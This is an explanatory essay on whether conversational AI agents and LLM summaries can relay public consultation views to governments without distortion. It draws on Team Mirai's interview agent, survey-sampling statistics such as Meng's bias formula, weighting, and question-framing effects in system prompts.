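# Can conversational agents relay public preferences to governments without distorting them?

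## What it means to relay public preferences faithfully

Governments also ask people for their opinions between elections, usually through a public consultation, which is a formal invitation from a public body for anyone to comment on a proposal. Replies often arrive as free text, sometimes by the thousand, and someone has to turn them into a document that a minister or committee can read. Some of these views now reach officials through large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can hold a conversation, sort comments into categories and write summaries. Public bodies use LLMs for part of the work of processing replies. Some organisations also set up an LLM as a conversational agent, which talks with people directly to ask for their views or to pass those views on.

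The fullest working example comes from Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that Takahiro Anno founded in May 2025. Anno won a seat in the upper house of the Diet, Japan's national legislature, that July, and the party took eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026. For its Mirai AI Interview, the party configures an agent to ask about one topic, such as a bill before the Diet, and posts a link on social media. The agent interviews whoever follows the link, and a model condenses the transcripts into a list of findings. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites the app's own dashboard, which showed more than 8,200 interviews on about fifteen topics by 7 December 2025, totaling some five thousand hours. *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, on Schneier on Security, puts the total at about eight thousand hours soon after the February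 election.

Nearly a third of the interview time up to December went to a single bill, which would shrink the Diet. One session on it, on 18 October, lasted forty minutes and drew about two dozen replies. The agent asked whether the respondent agreed with the cut, then why a smaller Diet would better reflect what the public wants, then what would change if the cut fell on seats filled by proportional representation. The respondent resisted discussing which seats would go and argued instead that the Diet must show it can reform itself, and that a cut in its size is a reform the public would easily understand. A tick-box survey would have recorded the respondent's agreement with the cut but not the reason for it.

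The summary of that consultation reduced more than 36,000 messages, including the agent's own questions, to thirteen findings with dozens of citations to individual interviews. Those citations leave out most of what residents wrote. The interviews averaged about 37 minutes (5,000 hours over 8,200 interviews), but Schneier and Sanders describe most conversations as short, so a minority of long sessions probably accounts for much of the time. A summary that drew on the text in proportion to its length would give more weight to those few talkative people.

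Anno uses the interviews to learn the range of views people hold, not as a vote count, and makes the decisions himself. He also makes the decisions on the suggestions that the party's Idobata bot files for its manifesto. He told Schneier and Sanders that the people who use the tools may be a self-selecting part of the population, and that the AI may give an incomplete or slanted picture of what they say.

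### The steps of the relay

Seven steps lie between a resident's view and an official's desk, and the view can change at any of them.

1. Recruitment. The organiser chooses how to spread the invitation, and people choose whether to answer. A link on a party's social media accounts is likeliest to reach people who already follow the party.
2. Question. The organiser settles the wording, the order and the background information. With a conversational agent, much of this sits in the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the agent what to ask and how to behave.
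3. Conversation. The agent's follow-up questions lead people to matters they might never have raised, such as proportional seats.
4. Coding. Staff or a model assign each comment to one or more themes, which are categories of opinion or reason such as "costs too much".
5. Summary. A writer, human or not, decides which themes to mention, how much room each gets and whose words to quote.
6. Aggregation. An aggregation rule turns many individual opinions into one collective result. It may be a majority count or a ranking. In Anno's case it is a politician's judgement.
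7. Delivery. The document reaches someone with power, who reads all of it, or the first page, or none.

Small losses compound as preferences pass from the public to the government. If each of seven steps kept 95 per cent of what mattered, and the losses were independent, about 70 per cent would reach the government.

For Team Mirai the last step is short because the party has seats in the Diet. In an email interview for HuffPost Korea, Anno said that opinions from Mirai Gikai, the party's separate platform for comments on bills, had formed the basis of questions in the Diet and drawn answers from the government (조, 2026, *일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로*). One person can currently file many opinions on the platform, and Anno plans to deal with mass submissions by linking it to My Number, Japan's national identity system.

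### Fidelity and representativeness

Anno's two worries are about fidelity and representativeness, and a relay can do well on one and badly on the other. Fidelity is how closely what officials receive matches what the participants said. Representativeness is how closely the participants' views match those of the whole population concerned.

A summary can faithfully report what participants said even if they don't represent the public. Suppose a council wants to close the high street to cars in a town of 10,000 adults, 40 per cent of whom support the closure. A cycling club shares the consultation link, and 150 of the 200 people who respond are in favour. The council's summary accurately reports that three-quarters of participants support the closure, but the participants are not representative of the town. Now suppose the council instead picks 200 residents at random, all of them respond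 and 80 are in favour, but a careless summary leads councillors to believe that three-quarters are. The summary has misreported a representative sample, and councillors are left with the same wrong figure for the town as in the first case.

The total error splits into two parts:

reported share − town's share = (reported share − participants' share) + (participants' share − town's share)

The first bracket measures lack of fidelity, and the second measures lack of representativeness. The two can cancel each other out, as the last row below shows.

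| Case | Town in favour | Participants in favour | Report | Fidelity error | Representativeness error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club's link, accurate summary | 40% | 75% | 75% | 0 | +35 | +35 |
| Random sample, inflated summary | 40% | 40% | 75% | +35 | 0 | +35 |
| Club's link, summary that overplays objections | 40% | 75% | 40% | −35 | +35 | 0 |

In the last case, a council that compared the report with a good opinion poll would find nothing wrong, even though the report badly misstates what the participants said. Each error therefore needs its own check and its own remedy. If the link reached only cyclists, the council needs a better sample, but that won't correct a bad summary, which calls for a better model.

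A faithful report also needs more than accurate percentages. Suppose thirty of the fifty objectors in the first case would accept the closure if the council kept the disabled parking bays. Reporting only that "a quarter opposed" would give the correct count but describe their views poorly, because it would leave out the condition, which is the part the council could have acted on.

Anno's refusal to count votes deals with part of the representativeness problem, because learning the range of opinion does not require getting the proportions right. Views that nobody who sees the link holds will still be missing. The approach also makes fidelity more important. A politician looking for new perspectives may want exactly the opinion that one participant in a thousand holds, and that opinion is among the easiest to lose when 36,000 messages are condensed into thirteen findings.

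### Opinions that exist and opinions that form

The town example assumes that every resident already had an opinion for the council to collect, but only some residents do. A woman who depends on a bus route knows what she thinks of a plan to cut it before anyone asks. But if someone asks her whether a smaller legislature should lose constituency seats or proportional ones, she may be working out an answer for the first time as she types, in which case there is no earlier opinion to check it against.

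Many theorists of democracy think it is good for discussion to change people's preferences. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that structured discussion improves preferences because people learn facts, meet objections they had not considered and often move to more moderate positions. They distinguish this from adding up the preferences people already have. On their account, an agent that only recorded first reactions would miss much of the value of asking. The Mirai interviewer tends towards this approach, since it answers people's questions and, according to Schneier on Security, even challenges their thinking.

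An agent that can help people think can also push them towards an answer, and the transcript may look much the same either way. Comparing a summary with what participants said won't show whether the agent pushed them. Two agents asking different follow-up questions could draw different answers from the same person, and an honest summary would relay either answer faithfully. An official needs to know whether a report contains what residents thought before the conversation or after it. Both are worth having, and an organiser can begin to separate them by asking the main question before and after the interview.

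### The human process as the standard of comparison

AI should be compared with the process it replaces, since no consultation delivers a perfect record of public opinion. In a large consultation, a few officials or a contractor read the replies, sometimes only a sample of them, and sort them under headings. Someone, possibly from the team that drafted the proposal, then writes a short note for the person who decides. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, call civil servants' analysis plausibly "lossy and biased" because people cannot reliably process so much text. This is an inference from human limits, not a measured error rate for any particular consultation.

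The earlier steps are no better. Enríquez and colleagues point out that open comment periods produce masses of text, much of it duplicated, and agencies struggle to extract anything useful from it. They also note that town halls favour people with time, confidence and speaking skill. The OECD's 2026 study, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, cites a 2023 survey in which fewer than one person in three thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation.

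By this standard, a model's mistake is a weak argument against using it if a contractor makes the same mistake more often, and speed is a weak argument for using it. In 2024 the English city of Cambridge used an AI tool to analyse residents' comments on design guidelines for its northern neighbourhoods. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a policy brief by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung on the OECD study, reports that the tool cut processing time by about half. That figure doesn't show whether the new report matched what residents wrote better or worse than the old kind would have.

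The pattern of mistakes may matter as much as their number. Ten human readers have different blind spots, which partly offset one another, while a single model can apply the same blind spot to every comment. The ideal human alternative to an interviewing agent is a trained interviewer, but few consultations can pay for thousands of interviews. The agent usually replaces a text box with no follow-up questions.

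### Who has fielded conversational interviewers

By late 2026, very few public bodies, if any, had clearly used an agent to interview residents for a consultation. Political parties, researchers and media organisations were the first to use such agents. The projects that Lazar and Manuali survey include Democratic Fine-Tuning, in which a chatbot talks with participants one at a time about the values at stake in an issue, and an initiative of the Philippine news organisation Rappler, in which an LLM asked focus groups questions and follow-ups.

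The OECD sorted fifty uses of AI in citizen participation, from 22 countries, into nine types. None is an agent that interviews residents one by one about their views. The closest type is a facilitator for live group discussions, such as the one that divided speaking time among 514 participants in a 2021 exercise by the Chilean Senate and Stanford University. Bertelsmann Stiftung counts fifteen tools for analysing comments, nine virtual assistants and eight translation tools among the fifty. The OECD warns against generalising from its cases. It collected them through desk research and could easily have missed a local trial of such an interviewing agent.

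Governments use conversational agents mostly to answer questions. The UK government launched GOV.UK Chat in its app in May 2026. *Conversational AI is coming to government* (Gold, 2026), an article by an executive at a technology supplier, reports more than 15,000 questions from over 7,800 users since a first rollout in March. Even answering questions carries risk. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Think Digital Partners, 2026) reports that a tax expert complained of misleading answers about childcare eligibility and capital gains tax. The article also mentions Consult, a separate government tool for analysing consultation responses. Bogotá's Chatico carries some information from residents to government, since they can use it to report corruption and urban management problems, but such reports are not interviews about policy.

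Two Japanese authorities have AI projects that may or may not involve a conversational agent. Gifu City began a trial in May 2026 of what PR Times' *PoliPoli Gov (AI β version)* (2026) describes as AI functions to collect and analyse citizens' opinions. That description would fit a comment form with automatic sorting and an AI interviewer equally well. Shizuoka Prefecture's *質疑応答*, a sheet of answers to bidders, covers a contract for an "attitude survey using AI" in fiscal 2026, but does not specify whether the AI will ask the questions or only process the answers.

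Caution explains some of the gap. In *A班報告 地方自治体 2025L組織*, Matsumoto interviewed an unnamed Japanese local government that uses AI throughout its offices but doesn't let residents use it directly, because a wrong answer from a public body does more damage than one from a company. Political parties also seem to have little demand for AI interviewers so far. Schneier on Security reports that Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party has agreed to use two of Team Mirai's tools, one for following bills and one for financial transparency, neither of which interviews people. Governments therefore supply most of the evidence about AI that reads comments, while AI that asks for them has been tested mainly by one party and in experiments.

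### The case for and the case against

The main argument for using conversational agents is scale. Enríquez and colleagues describe a lasting trade-off between serious discussion for a few people and shallow participation for many. Citizens' assemblies typically seat between 50 and 200 people, and even well-funded deliberative polls, which bring a representative sample together to discuss an issue, include no more than a few hundred. A model can process every comment instead of a sample, at a small extra cost for each one. Unlike a form, an agent can also ask follow-up questions, which is how the respondent of 18 October came to explain what a smaller Diet was for. Software can also handle many languages and spoken comments. The European Commission used machine translation to accept contributions to its Conference on the Future of Europe in all 24 official languages of the European Union.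 Bertelsmann Stiftung also cites the Swiss city of Lugano, which used an IBM tool to collect and transcribe about 2,500 spoken comments on self-driving vehicles.

Lazar and Manuali would keep LLMs out of formal democratic decision-making for two reasons. First, they argue that parts of the democratic process have value in themselves, and that automating those parts destroys this value. A resident who speaks to a councillor, for instance, has been heard by someone who must later face the voters, and an accurate transcript doesn't replace that. Second, people with unequal power and deep disagreements need procedures that are fair and open to inspection, so that the losing side can accept the outcome, and LLMs should not replace those procedures. There are also practical objections. Enríquez and colleagues favour AI but acknowledge that LLM summaries often under-represent minority viewpoints.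 The OECD finds broad agreement that technology cannot repair the weak link between consultations and policy, so even an excellent summary of residents' comments may not affect what a council does.

The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Lazar and Manuali welcome LLMs in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account, and Enríquez and colleagues cite with approval their division between this sphere and formal decision-making. Consultations are the hard case because nobody votes in them, yet they inform a formal decision. Lazar and Manuali observe that summarising already involves selecting and merging, and at the limit becomes a decision procedure that turns many inputs into a single output. If an official reads only thirteen findings, the model's selection determines which of the residents' points count. As safeguards, Team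 Mirai publishes every session anonymously, links the findings to individual interviews and leaves the choice to a politician who has to defend it. These protect residents only to the extent that someone checks the findings against the interviews.

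## Who takes part, and how far weighting can correct for it

Most of the people a public consultation concerns never answer it. Those who do answer have chosen to, which is called self-selection, so they tend to differ from those who don't. In Martin and Venugopal's *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026), a resident takes part when the likely effect on policy, plus the satisfaction of speaking up, outweighs the time, travel and childcare required. Replying takes the same effort for a woman who depends on a bus route as for a man who would save a few pence in tax if it closed, but she has far more reason to reply. The replies will therefore lean towards keeping the bus, whatever the town as a whole thinks.

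### Why more replies do not help

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed exactly how large the resulting error is:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the average view among people who replied minus the average in the whole population. The term f is the share of the population that replied. The term σ is the standard deviation of the view, which measures how divided the population is. For a yes-or-no question, it peaks at 0.5 when people split evenly. The term ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between replying and holding the view. It is zero when a person's opinion is unrelated to whether they reply.

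The error equals the covariance between replying and holding the view, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, which here are √(f(1 − f)) for replying and σ for the view. Dividing this product by f gives the formula. The formula holds however the organiser obtained the replies, provided that people report their views truthfully.

Suppose a city of one million people is evenly split over a plan, and 1.5 per cent of supporters and 0.5 per cent of opponents reply to a consultation. The council receives 7,500 replies in favour and 2,500 against, so it sees 75 per cent support. The share of residents who reply, f, is 0.01, so the middle term is √99, or about 9.95. The correlation between supporting the plan and replying is about 0.0503, which most researchers would call negligible, but it is enough to produce the council's 25-point error, since 0.0503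 × 9.95 × 0.5 is about 0.25.

Meng also works out how large a random sample would have the same typical error. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives this effective sample size as roughly f / (1 − f) divided by ρ², which is four for the city. Four people chosen at random from an evenly divided city would typically miss the true figure by 0.5/√4, which is also 25 points. Yet a council that applied the textbook margin of error to its 10,000 replies would report 75 per cent, give or take less than one point. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a misleading result.

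More publicity won't necessarily help. If the council doubled both response rates, it would have 20,000 replies and still see 75 per cent support. Even if every supporter and a third of opponents replied, two-thirds of the city would have answered and measured support would still be 75 per cent. The size of the error depends on the ratio between the two sides' response rates, and an advertising campaign that raises both rates by the same proportion doesn't change that ratio.

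In real surveys, a correlation much smaller than 0.05 can still make estimates far less accurate. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between being a Trump voter and saying so in a large academic survey of the 2016 US election. With that correlation, a survey of 2.3 million people, about 1 per cent of eligible voters, would estimate Trump's share no more accurately than a random sample of about 400.

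### Who speaks at local meetings

Some of the best evidence on who speaks up comes from local government in the United States, where meeting minutes often name the speakers and voter files give their ages and voting histories. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, coded public comments on new housing at planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017. They found 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers in the state's voter file. The speakers' average age was 59, against 51 for other voters. Women made up 43 per cent of speakers and 51 per cent of other voters. In Arlington, where they also checked property records, renters were 39 per cent of the population but 22 per cent of the speakers.

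Commenters differed from voters more in opinion than in age or sex. Sixty-three per cent of comments opposed the proposed housing and fewer than 15 per cent supported it, yet 56 per cent of voters in the same places had voted in 2010 to keep a state law promoting affordable housing. Self-selection may not account for all of the 40-point gap in support, because a voter can favour affordable housing in general but object to a block of flats next door. Einstein and colleagues expected many voters to do so.

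Meetings don't always lean against building. Martin and Venugopal transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 California cities and matched over 100,000 speakers to voter records. The speakers were about four years older than other registered voters, and 62 per cent were white and non-Hispanic, compared with 46 per cent of the others. Their comments on land use leaned slightly in favour of development, though ordinary residents were probably less favourable, because the data count developers and their representatives as members of the public. Given the difference from Boston, officials can't correct for self-selection by applying a standard discount to objections.

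*Still Muted* (Einstein, Glick and colleagues, 2021) examined whether letting people take part from home changes who speaks and what they support, by repeating the analysis after the pandemic moved the Massachusetts meetings online in 2020. Thirteen per cent of online comments supported new housing, against 14 per cent of in-person comments. The share of homeowners was 25 percentage points higher among online speakers than among voters, and the share of people over 50 was 22 points higher. The pandemic complicates the comparison between online and in-person meetings, since it took time and energy from renters and young families in particular.

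Martin and Venugopal had a cleaner test because California cities ended live remote comment at different times, often for incidental reasons such as an expired software contract. Ending it reduced the number of speakers per meeting by an estimated 1.8, from a base of about 16, but this drop is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The overall mix of speakers did not clearly change either, but their average age fell by 3.6 years in cities where speakers had been older and rose by 5.9 years where they had been younger, although the second estimate is less certain. Remote access seems to have helped older people take part in some cities and younger people in others.

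France ran a much larger exercise, the Grand Débat National, in 2019 after the "yellow vest" protests. Fondation Jean-Jaurès (2025), a French think tank, counts more than two million contributions in under three months, 1.9 million of them on an online platform. It reports that 400,000 people, or about 0.6 per cent of the population, answered the online consultation. If both figures describe the same platform, each person made almost five contributions on average, and the number of contributions greatly overstates how many people took part. Online participation was higher in départements with higher living standards and more graduates, even though the debate began with protests over the cost of living.

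### Weighting groups to their population share

Pollsters correct lopsided samples by weighting. In post-stratification, an analyst sorts the respondents into groups, finds the share in favour within each group, and averages those shares according to each group's size in the population:

weighted share = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

Here W is a group's share of the population and p is the share in favour among its respondents. The result is accurate if, within each group, the people who replied think like the people who did not.

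Suppose half the adults in the divided city are under 45. In the first version below, 80 per cent of younger adults and 20 per cent of older adults support the plan. Younger adults are three times as likely to reply as older adults, but within each age group, supporters and opponents are equally likely to reply. In the second version, both age groups are evenly split on the plan, and supporters of any age are three times as likely to reply as opponents.

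| What drives replies | Younger replies in favour | Older replies in favour | Unweighted result | Weighted result | True support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80% | 20% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Opinion | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

Weighting removes the whole error in the first version and none of it in the second. An analyst with only the replies could not tell which kind of error they contained.

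The European Union's consultation on clock changes contained both kinds. Between 4 July and 16 August 2018, the European Commission asked whether the EU should stop moving its clocks twice a year. The Commission's *Public Consultation on EU Summertime Arrangements* (2018) reports 4,552,330 valid replies after duplicates were removed, more than any earlier Commission consultation had received, and 84 per cent of them favoured ending the clock changes. Germany, with 16 per cent of the EU's population, supplied 70 per cent of the replies. Almost 4 per cent of Germans took part, compared with less than 1 per cent of the population in 25 of the 28 member states.

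Post-stratification by country would cut Germany's weight from 70 per cent to 16. The Commission's report gives exact results for only seven countries, from 95 per cent for abolition in Finland and Poland down to 44 per cent in Greece, and ranks the other 21 in a chart, so the weighted result can only be estimated as a range. Fourteen countries, including Germany and France, fall between Hungary's 90 per cent and the EU average. Seven more, the largest being Italy, fall between the average and 50 per cent. If the chart's EU average is the overall figure of 84 per cent, weighting by 2018 populations gives a result between about 77 and 88 per cent. Germany's large share of responses made little difference to the result, because respondents in most other countries also wanted abolition.

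Those respondents were still self-selected, and Ireland shows how much that can matter within one country. Before settling its position in 2019, the Irish government commissioned an opinion poll of 1,000 people and also ran an open survey, which drew more than 16,000 replies. The Government of Ireland's *Ireland to oppose ending of seasonal clock changes* describes the poll's sample as "aligned with the national population". The Irish Times' *State downplays results of its own poll* reports that 66 per cent of those polled favoured ending the clock changes. Staines (2019), in *Ireland will oppose EU plan to end seasonal clock changes*, puts the figure in the open survey at just over 81 per cent. If the poll was right, the open survey was off by 15 points, which made it about as accurate as a random sample of ten people. Giving Ireland its correct weight in an EU total would not correct that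 error.

Weighting by finer groups doesn't necessarily help. Around Boston, age and sex predicted who came to the meetings but not which attendees opposed the housing, so weighting the speakers by age and sex would have left most of the opposition in place. Analysts can weight only by characteristics whose totals they know for the whole population, and no census records how much people dislike the spring clock change.

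Weighting can also make a result look more reliable than it is. Many analysts report an effective sample size for weighted data, but *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the usual formula reflects only how uneven the weights are and ignores any remaining selection bias. That bias can be large even in professional polls. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines a survey of the 2024 US presidential election whose designers had matched its sample to the population. Non-response still cut the effective sample size by more than 99 per cent in the biggest states.

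### What a conversational agent changes

An agent mainly changes the effort and time that taking part requires. Replying becomes easier for people who find writing hard or speak another language, but it also takes longer. The Mirai interviews averaged about 37 minutes, while many people would fill in a form in five. A long interview suits people who have time to spare, trust the software and like explaining themselves.

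Hardly any public body has used an agent to interview residents, so there is little direct evidence on how age, education, language or trust in AI affects who starts and who finishes a consultation interview. The closest evidence comes from the studies of remote meetings. They suggest that making participation easier won't by itself make the participants representative, because it doesn't give people a stronger reason to take part.

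An interview also gives people a second chance to select themselves out, by leaving before the end. The two stages multiply:

odds among finished interviews = odds in the population × ratio of starting rates × ratio of finishing rates

In the divided city, supporters and opponents are equal in number, but supporters are three times as likely to start an interview, so they make up 75 per cent of those who start. If supporters who start are also twice as likely to finish, they outnumber opponents 6 to 1 among finished interviews, and apparent support rises to 86 per cent. If their transcripts are also twice as long, supporters will have written 92 per cent of the text that a model then summarises. If supporters were instead more likely to drop out, dropout would cancel part of the error caused by unequal starting.

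Trust in AI causes the most trouble when it is correlated with the opinion being measured. For example, a police force might use an agent to ask residents about facial recognition cameras. Residents who dislike having a machine judge their faces may also dislike being interviewed by one, and many will close the page. The consultation would then undercount opponents of the cameras. A paper form or a telephone line alongside the agent would give them another way to reply.

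Correcting for people who drop out is easier than correcting for people who never start, because those who leave early have usually answered something. If the agent asks for the respondent's overall view first, the organiser can compare those who left with those who stayed, and then weight the finished interviews to match the split among everyone who began. This restores the balance on that first question, though not necessarily on the reasons people would have given later. It also can't correct for residents who never opened the link, because the organiser has no answers from them.

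### Reasons instead of percentages

Defenders of consultations often reply that officials, like Anno, want reasons rather than a percentage, and that a good argument is just as good when an unrepresentative person makes it. At the Boston meetings, opponents of new housing described water in basements and flooded streets. One accurate report of a flooded street is enough, because a planner can go and look at it.

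An open consultation can be better than a random sample at finding rare facts. Suppose 1,000 of the city's million residents know that a proposed cycle route floods in heavy rain. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of replying, about five will write in, and the chance that none does is below 1 per cent. A random panel of 200 people has only an 18 per cent chance of including anyone who knows about the flooding.

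This advantage disappears if the people who know don't reply. Suppose those 1,000 residents mostly speak a language the council hasn't published the consultation in, and each has a 0.01 per cent chance of replying. Nine times out of ten nobody will mention the flooding, and thousands more replies from other neighbourhoods won't change that. An agent that speaks the residents' language could make them more likely to reply, if someone tells them it exists.

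Officials must also decide which reasons matter most, and that often depends on how many people hold them. In Massachusetts, supporters of new housing were more likely to mention affordability, while opponents talked more about traffic, flooding and safety. A board that heard four opponents for every supporter would hear much more about traffic than about affordability.

Ireland's two surveys differed even more over reasons than over the clocks. If only one part of the island stopped changing its clocks, the Republic and Northern Ireland would be in different time zones for part of the year. In the poll, 82 per cent opposed any measure that could cause this. In the open survey, only 21 per cent said that Ireland must stay in the same time zone as the North, and 67 per cent said the issue had no effect on their opinion. Any difference in the wording of the questions could hardly explain such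 a large gap. A government spokesman told Staines that the open survey probably attracted people with strong opinions on clocks but not necessarily on the border. Concern about having two time zones on the island settled the government's position, but only a minority of respondents to the open survey shared it.

Politicians are also tempted to treat a large consultation as a vote. Before the results of the clock-change consultation came out, the Commission said it was not a referendum and would not settle the matter alone, according to the South Tyrolean news site Stol.it. In its own report, the Commission warns that consultations are not statistically representative. Yet its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, told German television, "People want this, we're doing this," the South China Morning Post reported. According to a document from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate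 EU laws, progress there stalled in 2019, and the Commission launched a new study of the likely effects only in February 2026.

The defence holds when a single well-founded comment could change the decision, as with the flooded cycle route, but not when officials would act differently on learning that 30 per cent of residents shared a view instead of 70 per cent. Most consultations include both kinds of question.

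### Random recruitment

The organiser can address self-selection directly by choosing whom to ask. If 1,000 randomly chosen residents all reply, the result will usually fall within three percentage points of the truth, whether the population is that of a town or a country. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough if the cook has stirred the pot.

Few random samples are that complete, because people can decline. If the council invites 20,000 residents at random and supporters accept three times as often as opponents, it will again see 75 per cent support. In an evenly divided city, the two sides' acceptance rates must be within about 7 per cent of each other (10 and 10.7 per cent, for example) to keep the bias below the typical error of a true random sample of 1,000.

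The organisers of the Grand Débat drew participants for its regional conferences by lot. Apouey and Fourniau (2025), in *Données brutes d'observation des Conférences citoyennes régionales du Grand débat national*, report that the conferences in metropolitan France still had too few women, people aged 18 to 35 and manual workers.

Random invitations nevertheless have two advantages over an open link. They go to people who don't follow the party or the cycling club that shared the link, including people with no strong opinion. The organiser also knows whom it invited, so it can see which districts or age groups are not answering and send them reminders, offer them payment or telephone them. With an open link, it doesn't know who saw the invitation and ignored it.

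Conversational agents make this remedy more affordable. Five hundred interviews of 37 minutes each take more than 300 hours, which is expensive with trained interviewers but cheap with software. An organiser could spend the savings on finding and persuading people who would not otherwise take part. It can still keep an open link, since volunteers are good at raising rare facts, but it should report the two groups separately. If the council added 500 representative interviews, split evenly, to its 10,000 existing replies, the combined figure would fall only from 75 to 74 per cent.

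## How the question and the agent's instructions shape the answer

Even a perfectly random sample gives a misleading result if the organiser asks a slanted question. A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how the organiser words, orders or introduces a question. Weighting can't remove it, because every group has answered the same slanted question. A conversational agent's system prompt may also be slanted, and residents don't usually see it.

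### Four wording effects

In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment on two questions that should have drawn equivalent answers. Half of an American sample heard "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and the other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Frankovic reports in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75 per cent would not allow the speeches, but only 54 per cent would forbid them. According to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, count 36 repetitions in ten countries that all found the effect. But it depends on the subject. A 1989 American survey about a speech by an admitted communist found almost no gap (34 per cent would forbid it and 35 per cent would not allow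 it).

People also tend to agree with what an interviewer proposes. In August 2025, researchers randomly assigned people on two American online panels to see either a claim about an election campaign or its opposite. The affirmative wording raised apparent belief in the claims by about 5 percentage points on the better panel and 12 on the other, which seems to have had more careless or dishonest respondents. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran wording experiments in the United States in the 1970s, found this tendency less clear-cut than they expected, according to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011). Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* adds that the tendency is stronger when an interviewer is present than when people fill in a form alone, and a conversational agent could resemble either situation.

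The order of questions can matter even more than the wording. In a 1948 experiment, 37 per cent of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the country, but the figure was 73 per cent among those first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. Thinking about fair treatment for their own side apparently reminded people to be fair to the other. Modern repetitions have produced weaker results. Silber and colleagues report a clear effect in only 36 per cent of the samples, although the pooled results point the same way.

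Leaving out an answer changes the result too. Schuman and Presser asked whether local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals, and 6.8 per cent of people said they didn't know. When the question offered "not enough information" as an answer, 29.0 per cent chose it. Without that option, about a fifth of the public had appeared to think the courts were either too harsh or not harsh enough. Open questions also affect which answers people give. In a poll after the 2008 presidential election, 58 per cent of voters picked the economy from a list as the issue that mattered most to them, but only 35 per cent named it unprompted. An agent that asks "What matters to you here?" will therefore miss some reasons that people would recognise as their own.

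### The same choices in a system prompt

The Mirai interviewer's opening question has two of these faults. In the English version that Schneier and Sanders give, it is "Do you agree that the Diet should be shrunk?" This proposes one side and invites agreement, and it doesn't mention a larger Diet or having no opinion. The party could have written either of these instead:

- "Should the Diet have fewer members than now, about the same number, or more? Or do you not have a view yet?"
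- "Some people want a smaller Diet, to show that politicians can reform themselves. Others want to keep its present size, so that small parties don't lose seats. Which is closer to your view, or are you undecided?"

A question that supplies no reasons suits a party that wants to learn people's own. Supplying reasons helps people who have never thought about the issue, but some of them will repeat what they have just read. In both cases the software should shuffle the order of the options. Spelling out the opposing side might make little difference to the result. Schuman and Presser found that it hardly mattered when the original question already implied that side.

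Background facts can shift answers much further. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68 per cent of Americans favoured military action to remove Saddam Hussein. When the question added that thousands of American troops might become casualties, support was 43 per cent. A system prompt can hold pages of such background, and the agent may draw on any of it. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025) gave their chatbot general instructions, the purpose of the interview, one of four follow-up styles and a summary of research on stress caused by technology. In their example, an imaginary participant says that technology does a lot of good but can also be stressful, and the follow-ups in all four styles ask about the stress. That makes sense in a study of stress, but a council agent briefed only on a high street's problems could treat every mixed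 opinion as a complaint.

The High Court in England found a government consultation unlawful because the department had failed to explain its proposals adequately, Local Government Lawyer reports. In 2023 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions had consulted on changes to the test that decides who is too ill to work. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the consultation did not explain that the changes could significantly affect people's benefits, or that some voluntary activities would become compulsory. In *Clifford v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the judge, Calver (2025), noted that some claimants stood to lose £390.06 a month.

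The court based its decision on missing information, not leading questions, and the legal standard is high because courts usually look for something "clearly and radically wrong". But the principle that people need enough information for intelligent consideration would presumably also apply to an agent's briefing. Gowling WLG notes the court's point that an expert might have worked out the consequences, but many other people would not. An agent could explain to each claimant what a change would mean for them, provided the department had included the losses in the prompt.

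Organisers can also rule topics out. In 2023 the Canadian province of Alberta surveyed residents about replacing the national pension plan with a provincial one. Mount Royal University's *Alberta denies media company's request for pension survey data* reports political scientist Duane Bratt's complaint that the government asked about lower contributions, higher benefits and a retirement bonus, but never about whether to leave the national plan. Global News' *21 months after conducting pension survey, government releases results* (2025) reports that 63 per cent of respondents opposed a provincial plan and 10 per cent supported it. If Bratt described the questions correctly, respondents could say whether they wanted a provincial plan only in the form's comment space. An agent instructed to steer people back to its listed topics would have prevented them from saying it at all.

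In 2025 the province ran six more online surveys for its Alberta Next panel, which considered how to gain more independence from the federal government. Global News' *Danielle Smith's Alberta Next panel makes changes to 3 surveys* reports that three of them, on a provincial pension plan, police force and tax agency, gave people no way to reject the idea. After almost 32,000 people had responded, the government added "none of the above" to the pension and police surveys. AlbertaPolitics.ca (2025), a critic of the exercise, called the surveys push polls (campaign messages presented as polls) and objected that people had to watch a government video first.

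A slanted survey can still point to a real majority, but in this case it took a separate poll to show that. The province's premier, Danielle Smith, said the panel's results had inspired a referendum on immigration, and in a poll by Leger, more than 60 per cent supported each of the referendum's immigration questions, according to the Western Standard.

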